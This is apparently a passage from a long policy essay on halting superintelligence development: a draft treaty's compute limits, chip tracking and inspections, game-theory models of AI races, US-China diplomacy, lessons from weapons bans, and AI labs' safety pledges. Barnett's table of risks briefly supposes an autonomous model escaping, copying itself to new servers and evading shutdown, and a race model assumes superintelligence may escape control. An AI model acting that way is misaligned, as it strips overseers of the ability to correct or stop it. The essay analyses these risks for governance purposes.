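Limits on operations are of little use unless inspectors know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, and gives each country 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At a realistic speed they perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, which gives these times:

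10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about 2 years

The largest cluster that could legally escape monitoring would therefore need two years for an illegal training run. A hidden cluster of 100 chips would need only about four months, and the paper concedes that clusters become difficult to find at around that size. Sites with more than 10,000 chips are much easier to find, because satellites can pick out their buildings, power lines and waste heat. These sites are expected to be registered on the first day, clusters of 1,000 chips by the tenth day and clusters of 100 by the hundredth. Clusters of 16 are not expected to be registered until the second year, although the paper sets a deadline of 120 days. Even an honest government might miss that deadline, so a dishonest one could use the difficulty as an excuse.

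The technical body would also track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and production would stop wherever tracking was impossible. This is one of the more practical parts of the plan, because few companies make the crucial components. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and two or three firms dominate the market for the memory that AI chips need. Members could trade AI chips with one another but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders, which would give countries a reason to join. Taiwan's membership would be difficult because China claims the island. Under the plan, Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

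Inside the data centres, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would allow only inference. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the owner's declared jobs. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

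The most intrusive articles restrict research. They forbid work on better AI chips, on training across scattered sites, and on making general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative, because if training methods kept improving at their recent pace, ordinary home computers could eventually train dangerous models. To enforce the rules, governments would interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in some organisations. The leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor this way. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, which satellites and chip records would not reveal.

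For the rest, each country would rely on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. A country could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, which the host would have to open within 24 hours. A serious weakness is that the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but it would be much weaker evidence than an inspector's report.

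Under the draft, members would first respond to violations with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage AI projects through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb the hardware, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. This also applies to countries that never joined. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Such threats might deter a small state, but the countries that matter most are the United States and China, and it is hard to believe that either would let the other bomb its data centres without retaliating. The proposal itself cites North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its weapons despite sanctions.

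They also concede that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments might also abuse their new power to monitor computers and researchers. The authors reply to this last point that superintelligence built by a private company might leave ten people or fewer in control of the most powerful technology in the world. This reply is fair if someone would otherwise soon build a superintelligence that its owners could control. If nobody can control one, or if it is still decades away, the new monitoring powers need a different justification.

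### The objection that China would go ahead

The usual objection to a treaty is that each country would do better by breaking it. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. It warned that an American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Amodei argues similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and gives this as a reason for calling a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable".

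This example tests the objection with invented numbers. Two states can each race to build superintelligence or stop. Building it first is worth B = 100, and a state that is beaten loses L = 50. If anyone builds it, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each state loses C = 1,000. If both race, they split the prize.

| What happens | Payoff to the state | If p = 8% | If p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
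| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | B − pC | 20 | −100 |
| Both race | B/2 − pC | −30 | −150 |
| It stops while the other races | −L − pC | −130 | −250 |

At a risk of 8%, racing is better for each state whatever the other does. It yields 20 instead of 0 if the other stops, and −30 instead of −130 if the other races. Both therefore race and end up with −30, although both would have had 0 if they had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation that opponents of a treaty have in mind.

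If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, a state that is sure the other will stop should stop too, since racing alone would yield −100. But if the other races, racing is still better, at −150 instead of −250. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side wants to stop if the other does. With these payoffs, a state should stop if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. One game changes to the other at p = B/C, or 10% here, where the prize for racing alone equals the expected cost of catastrophe. Below 5%, both states are better off if both race than if both stop.

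So the objection holds only for some estimates of the risk. In an assurance game, inspections can be enough, because each side will comply if it is confident that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, the treaty also needs penalties for cheating. At a risk of 8%, a state gains 20 by racing alone. A penalty of 50 with a 50% chance of detection would outweigh that gain, because the expected loss is 25.

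### A model in which stopping pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) take the argument further in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, its superintelligence has a 15% chance of escaping control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If a pausing state wins, there is no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and an escape harms both states by C, so C = 5 means that an escape is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

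A state's chance of winning depends on its lead and on σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Let P be its chance when both states make the same choice. It should then pause, if its rival pauses, when

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

and it should pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

For two equal states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. Between the thresholds, both could pause or both could race, depending on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

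The higher threshold exists because a state that pauses alone in the model can still win. Pausing against a racing rival cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but also lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, because the reckless side no longer always wins. If a catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction in risk is worth more than the lost chance of victory. In the simpler illustration above, pausing alone was never worthwhile because it did not reduce the risk.

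The result changes when one state is ahead. If a state has an 88% chance of winning, it should pause whatever its rival does once C exceeds about 1.4, but the weaker state will join it only once C exceeds about 3.6. Between those values, the stronger state pauses while the weaker one races to catch up, which the authors call Subversion. By this reasoning, China would be harder to persuade than the United States because it is behind. The Scher treaty would help a little, because it would remove the American lead and give China an equal seat on the council.

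Many people would think extinction more than nine times as bad as winning the race is good. If governments agreed, and accepted the 15% figure, the model implies that they would already have paused. They haven't, which suggests that their leaders think the risk is much smaller, that they care mostly about what happens during their own time in office, or that the model makes pausing too attractive. The model may do this because it lets a state that pauses go on to win safely, so its "pause" amounts to careful development with perfect safety. Under the Scher treaty, no state can win while the halt lasts, and it isn't known whether a long halt would reduce the risk to zero.

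Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, which would move the world towards a stable pause. They cite opinion polls, open letters and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This evidence is thin, because a single poll cannot show that worry is rising and a government can pay for a safety institute while subsidising a race. Rapid progress in AI also reduces uncertainty about superintelligence, which in their model works against a pause. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because states see less point in racing for something they may never get. Rapid progress may therefore make leaders both more afraid of superintelligence and more eager to have it.

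Both calculations ignore the possibility that governments disagree about the risk. Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, Washington puts p at 20% and Beijing puts it at 8%. Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and if Washington knows this, it will race too. One government that doubts the risk is enough to start a race, so shared evidence about accidents could matter as much as inspections.

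There are also more than two developers. If a state has two rivals, each with an independent 70% chance of stopping, the chance that both stop is only 49%. Secret cheating lowers confidence further, since no state can directly see what its rivals have chosen. A few hidden projects, or even just a widespread belief that they exist, could bring confidence below the level at which stopping makes sense. States also don't act on a single set of interests. The paper notes that a president who faces an election within four years may prefer a short-term success to a safer future for the country.

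### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Even governments that wanted to keep a treaty might wait too long. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes fifteen ways this could happen. Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, judges each danger by whether it would make a similar treaty unworkable.

| Mechanism | How it undermines restraint | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
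| Existing chips disappear from view | Smuggling, stockpiling and sales to many small buyers leave enough untracked chips for secret training | With difficulty |
| New chips become hard to track | More factories, or a simpler way to make chips, create supplies outside the monitors' reach | With difficulty |
| Owners deceive the monitors | Rivals stop trusting the equipment, and may insist on switching chips off | Yes |
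| Distributed training improves | Developers combine many small clusters into one large training run | With difficulty |
| Algorithms improve | Dangerous models need less and less computing | Almost impossible |
| New kinds of AI appear, or models reason for longer | Capability rises without more training compute | Almost impossible |
| Research limits fail | Researchers move abroad or join secret state programmes | With difficulty |
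| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Nobody can prove that its owner has deleted every copy | Almost impossible |
| Such a model gets out | Anyone with a few chips can run it | Almost impossible |
| An autonomous model escapes | It copies itself to new servers and evades attempts to shut it down | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Voters and businesses oppose restraint | With difficulty |
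| AI companies gain influence | They lobby against limits and may use AI for propaganda | Yes |
| States refuse inspections | Nobody can confirm that rivals have stopped | Yes |
| Nobody is willing to punish violators | Threats no longer deter | Yes |
| The balance of power changes | War, or a larger number of AI powers, rules out a deal led by Washington and Beijing | With difficulty |

The dangers reinforce one another. Better algorithms, for instance, matter more when there are many untracked chips to run them on. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction each year in the computing needed for a given capability. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the treaty's limit of 10^24 in a little over four years at the slower rate, or in about 14 months at the faster one.

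The difference between training a model and running it matters most. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors can find, but a single small cluster can run the finished model. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would therefore have to monitor even small clusters. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a directly harmful one. The draft treaty was written in the belief that existing models could not yet speed up AI research much. METR's finding that AI accounts for most of the doubled pace at Anthropic casts doubt on this. If the strongest internal models of late 2026 already meet Barnett's definition, a treaty that let everyone keep running existing models would no longer be enough.

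Barnett recommends five measures, none of which would slow AI development by itself:

- Governments should find out where AI chips are, crack down on smuggling, and require new chips to report their location. They should also encourage small users to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips.
- They should keep chip production in few hands, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment.
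- They should pay for research into monitoring that can tell training from inference and withstand tampering by a state.
- Developers should have to report their models' capabilities, their accidents and their stocks of chips, with legal protection for whistleblowers and perhaps resident inspectors.
- The United States and China should exchange information, such as the locations of their major data centres.

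Nobody can say in advance when the option to stop will disappear, so Barnett concludes that governments should act early. The argument is persuasive for measures that impose little burden, such as reporting. Keeping chips in a few large data centres is a harder choice, since it would strengthen the cloud companies and might further increase their political influence, another danger in the table.

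### Where governments stand

Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. TechRadar's article on the calls for *Pacing the Frontier* quotes him as saying that the United States led China in AI and that he wanted "to keep it that way". According to the blogger Alberto, Altman suggested that Trump might win a Nobel Peace Prize for agreeing to a slowdown.

China also disliked the idea of pacing, or at least Amodei's version of it. Beijing said it came from a "Cold War playbook", and Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, complained of fearmongering and malicious competition. The state-run newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from governing the technology. This reaction is hardly surprising, since Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and that export controls on chips should continue. It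 shows that China would reject a slowdown designed to keep it behind, but it is much weaker evidence of how China would respond to a treaty that bound both countries equally.

Xi Jinping has since asked several times for AI to stay under human control. During his visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts together. They are nearly the same, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI". Because Trump's administration uses "Super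 Intelligence" for all AI, the American text of a treaty against superintelligence would need a different term.

The channel resembles the hotlines states have used to avoid accidental war. It could give both governments the same evidence about how dangerous AI is, which would help if they disagree about the risk. But the governments did not explain what counts as an incident or which agencies would use the channel, as the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô (2026) pointed out. By mid-November they still had not said who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning system also depends on each side's willingness to admit its own accidents, so it cannot reveal a project that a government wants to hide.

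Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This promise restricts how armies use AI but not how capable it becomes. Still, Scher and colleagues imagine governments reaching their treaty in stages, starting with a joint declaration on forbidden uses and then secure lines of communication. Washington and Beijing have taken versions of both steps. Governments would later warn each other before very large training runs, and would negotiate limits only after that.

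Wider agreements have so far been vague. At Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration that raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. A network of national safety institutes followed, but the signatories did not agree to cap anything.

Meanwhile the United States has tightened its export controls. On 16 November it announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using them in data centres there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Trump has suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist.

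Supporters of the export controls on AI chips argue that a larger American lead would make it safer for American companies to slow down. The controls may also keep chips out of places inspectors could not reach. But they give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and outsiders would find a second supply chain harder to monitor than the present one. They also make any American proposal to slow down look like another attempt to hold China back. Under the Scher treaty, members that accept inspections could buy AI chips from one another, and the United States could offer China the same terms. Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls while seeking cooperation on safety, which protects the American lead but leaves China with less to gain from an agreement.

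## Treaties that ban weapons: biological, chemical and nuclear testing

Governments have agreed to ban biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear test explosions, but the bans differ in how compliance is checked. The ban on biological weapons has no inspections. International inspectors enforce the chemical weapons ban by visiting chemical factories, and they have supervised the destruction of stockpiles. A worldwide network of sensors detects nuclear tests. Anyone drafting a treaty to halt AI development would have to choose among similar methods.

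### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. His advisers thought that germs were slow to act, hard to aim and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, took effect in 1975 and now has 189 members. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes.

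Whether the Biological Weapons Convention bans something depends on what its owner intends to do with it. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and research on defending against a germ usually begins with growing it. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

In April 1974, two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Its scientists engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to send inspectors, and as late as 1988 some American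 scientists found that explanation plausible. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Researchers then worked out where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Western governments learned the size of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet biologist, fled to Britain in 1989 and said it was ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, confirmed this after he moved to the United States in 1992. Whistleblowers can expose what satellites miss, but it took fifteen years for one to come forward from an organisation with tens of thousands of staff.

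Alibekov said he and his colleagues had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites during an exchange of visits and found no weapons programme. Alibekov had made anthrax weapons, so he had a motive to offer this excuse. But if it is even partly true, inspections would have helped the United States prove its own honesty, and might have removed one Soviet reason for cheating.

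Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections after the Cold War. A group of experts examined 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that none would be enough alone, but some combinations could help. Negotiators then spent more than six years on a protocol with compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of drug companies and of the country's defences against biological weapons.

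The first complaint was reasonable, since a government can sterilise a small fermenter before inspectors arrive. The second became awkward weeks later, when reporters revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts and a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The government called this work defensive, and it may have been, but inspectors would have had good reason to ask about it.

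The treaty's members still rely on good faith and voluntary annual declarations, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and its allies of breaking the treaty through more than 300 laboratories worldwide. He produced no documents, and the accused governments have no inspectors' reports they could use to refute him.

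### Chemical weapons: declarations, inspections and supervised destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Each member must declare its chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle chemicals on three lists. The first list contains substances with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. The third includes phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and which manufacturers now use in large amounts to make plastics. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check the declarations. It planned 200 industrial inspections for 2025 and 241 for 2027, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025).

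A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host has no right to refuse, and the organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The proposed AI treaty, by contrast, would let a single council member block a search. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the chemical treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

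Eight states declared chemical weapons. Russia had about 41,000 tons and the United States about 31,000, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so they held nearly all of the declared total. While the destruction plants were running, inspectors stayed on site, watched through cameras and checked the records. *Destruction*, by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), reports 2,053 inspections at 46 of these plants, which took as much time as one person working without a break for 647 years. States also declared 97 factories that had produced chemical weapons, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful uses.

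On 7 July 2023 workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, bringing the total destroyed to 72,304 tonnes, according to OPCW (2023). The United States finished 11 years after the latest date the treaty allowed, because safe destruction was slow and expensive. Inspectors could see the remaining weapons, which made it easier for other members to tolerate the delay. The OPCW is judging its own work when it calls the convention the most successful disarmament treaty of its kind, but no other treaty has led states to destroy so large a declared arsenal under international supervision.

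### Syria and the poisonings blamed on Russia

Inspectors can most easily count the weapons a government declares. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed at least 1,144 people in the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta, by one count in Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*; another puts the toll at 1,466. After the United States threatened air strikes, Bashar Assad's government, which denied responsibility for the attack, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international mission removed them from the country, and the OPCW verified their destruction.

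Assad kept part of the programme. The OPCW's specialists soon found gaps in his declaration and spent the next decade asking about them. When his government fell in December 2024, 19 questions were still open, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2024). By then investigators had found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons in nine cases. Some of the attacks involved chlorine, which a treaty could not sensibly ban countries from owning because people need it to purify water. Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN-backed investigation in 2017, and the convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

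The new Syrian government let the inspectors in, and in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The OPCW suspected about 100 sites beyond the 26 that Assad had declared (AP, 2026). Syrian officials counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions (Karabacak, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, though none of the 42 contained any chemical agent, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*.

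The inspectors knew for years that Assad was lying, but could not make him stop. The treaty was still useful, because 1,300 tonnes of chemicals left Syria early in the civil war. Islamic State might otherwise have captured some of them in the decade of fighting that followed.

The Russian cases involve much smaller quantities. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons in September 2017. Six months later, someone put Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, on the door handle of former Russian spy Sergei Skripal's home in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died after being exposed to the poison months later. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have ordered the attack, according to L'Orient Today's *Putin authorised 2018 Novichok poisoning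 of ex spy, UK inquiry says*.

Five European governments also blame Russia for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with Novichok in 2020. In FCDO's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026), they said that his death in a Russian prison in 2024 was very probably caused by epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. They say laboratory analysis confirmed the toxin was in his body. They infer that the Russian state gave it to him, and the inference is strong because he was in its custody.

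Russia denies the charge. The Insider's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения в отравлении* reports that Russia's ambassador to the OPCW also argued that toxins fall under the biological treaty and outside the organisation's remit. This would benefit Russia, because the biological treaty has no inspectors. It is also a poor reading of the chemical treaty, whose first list includes two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin.

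Inspectors who look for tonnes of nerve agent are unlikely to find the tiny amount needed for an assassination. The ban therefore depends more on punishment, which so far has not been enough. After the Salisbury poisoning, more than 20 countries expelled over 150 Russian diplomats. If the five governments are right, Russia poisoned Navalny two years later and again in 2024. In its latest response, in July 2026, Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

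### Nuclear testing: a treaty that never took effect

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *30 years later* (2026), from IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, credits the agreement to protests over the tests' damage to health and the environment. Underground tests remained legal, largely because seismologists could not reliably tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviet Union offered three. The partial ban did far more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race. Governments moved their tests underground, and well over half of all nuclear tests took place after the ban.

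The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion. Negotiators in Geneva could not agree unanimously, as their rules required, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine have not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Support is broad elsewhere, with 179 ratifications. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that the American arsenal might become unreliable without tests and that other countries could hide small explosions.

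The monitoring network operates anyway, with most of its planned 337 stations and laboratories already working. It uses four methods. Seismometers measure vibrations in the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. Underwater microphones record blasts in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. Other stations filter the air for radioactive particles and gases, especially xenon, which can leak from an underground test and show that the explosion was nuclear.

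Seismologists can also estimate an explosion's size. For a test in hard rock, a common formula is

magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

An explosion of one kiloton, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, produces a seismic magnitude of about 4.5, and ten kilotons produce 5.2. North Korea's first test, in 2006, measured about 4.1, which implies a third of a kiloton. Its 2017 test measured about 6.1, which implies roughly 160 kilotons, or ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. These yields are rough estimates, because the type of rock and the depth of the explosion also affect the magnitude.

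A government could try to muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In the best conditions this might weaken the signal by a factor of 70. A one-kiloton explosion would then have a magnitude of only

4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(1/70) ≈ 3.1

Small earthquakes and mining blasts of about that size are common. But the government would have to dig the cavity without anyone noticing and keep the radioactive gas from escaping. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, says the network can detect even a relatively small explosion anywhere in the world, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). That is probably true of most tests useful for developing a new bomb, but not of experiments that release only a tiny amount of nuclear energy. The United States has voiced suspicions about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019,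 and both countries deny testing. On-site inspections might settle such disputes, but the treaty allows them only once it takes effect.

Between 1945 and 1996 governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, or about 40 a year. Since then there have been about ten, counting near-simultaneous explosions as one test. India and Pakistan each tested twice in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

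This restraint has been under strain since late 2025, when President Trump accused Russia and China of testing and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia said it would test only if the United States did so first. At the end of August 2026, when the UN General Assembly discussed the matter, the United States and Russia had still only threatened to resume testing. Floyd warns that one test would lead to others. The United States also has a selfish reason to hold back, because China would probably learn more from a new round of tests. The United States has already carried out more than 1,000, compared with China's 45.

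### Why some bans hold

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Doubtful: slow and hard to aim | High against unprotected people, low against well-equipped armies | High for a new nuclear state, lower for one with a long record of tests |
| Visibility | Very low | High for stockpiles, very low for small amounts | High, except for tiny explosions |
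| Civilian uses | Nearly all the equipment | Many of the ingredients | Almost none |
| Capable states | Dozens | Dozens | About nine |
| Cost of being caught | Low for the Soviet Union | Expulsions, sanctions, sometimes air strikes | Sanctions, and rivals may test too |
| Record | A huge secret programme | Declared stockpiles gone, some cheating | About ten tests in 30 years, none by a signatory that outsiders have proved |

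Low military value probably helped all three bans, but governments have judged that value differently. Nixon's advisers saw little use for biological weapons, while Soviet leaders saw enough to employ tens of thousands of people to work on them. Assad found chemical weapons useful against civilians who had no gas masks.

Weapons activity that is easier to observe is discovered sooner. The monitoring network picked up North Korea's nuclear tests within minutes, the OPCW doubted Syria's declaration within about a year, and the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for fifteen years. But detection deters only governments that care about the consequences. North Korea kept testing openly under heavy sanctions because its leaders wanted the bomb more than they feared the punishment.

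Detecting equipment is less helpful when it also has civilian uses, because an inspector who finds a fermenter still has to work out what it is for. The test ban avoids this problem by forbidding all nuclear explosions, including civilian ones like those the Soviet Union once used to dig reservoirs and put out burning gas wells, so nobody needs to prove what an explosion was for. It also helps that few countries can build a nuclear bomb, while many have the skills to make nerve gas or grow anthrax.

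Three treaties are too few to separate these causes, and the treaties may have had less effect than the before-and-after figures suggest. The United States gave up biological weapons before there was a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons, and all five established nuclear powers had stopped testing by the time the 1996 treaty opened for signature. In each case, at least some of the strongest states had already decided they could do without the weapon or the test. The treaties then made it harder for those states to reverse their decisions and put pressure on others to follow.

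AI training shares some of the features that made the test ban work. It takes large data centres that few countries can build, and inspectors could find them. But training produces no distinctive signal like a seismic wave, and a forbidden run uses the same buildings and chips as a permitted one, just as a germ-weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory. AI also has enormous civilian uses, and governments expect great military value from it. Neither Washington nor Beijing has decided that it can do without more capable systems. Partial success would be worth less than it was in Syria, since one hidden project might be enough to build superintelligence. No such treaty exists, so nobody knows what the consequences of being caught would be. A limit on training compute would still share the test ban's best feature, which is that inspectors would not have to judge what the developer intended.

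## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have held back on their own

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all slowed down or withheld something in 2026, although no treaty or American law required an AI company to stop training a model that year. They had also published safety policies that set out when they would stop. The companies wrote these policies themselves and have revised them several times.

### The promise to pause, and its withdrawal

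Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set precautions against theft and misuse for each level. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate precautions in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which ruled out further work on any model whose risk stayed "critical" after safeguards. Google published a framework in May 2024, and Meta did so in February 2025.

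The companies soon added exceptions. Google wrote in February 2025 that its precautions might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic began with a smaller retreat. In 2023 it had promised to define the fourth safety level, including early-warning tests for it, before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level precautions without having published those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated, and the company said its current policy did define the capabilities that would call for the fourth level. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the third level's security standard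 so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) describes this change as minor in its version history.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

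Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *responsible scaling policy v3*. He acknowledged that readers could easily have taken the old policy for a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the piece replied that if the promise had always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have written that down. The critic's argument is stronger, because Anthropic itself now describes the earlier policy as a commitment to keep risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

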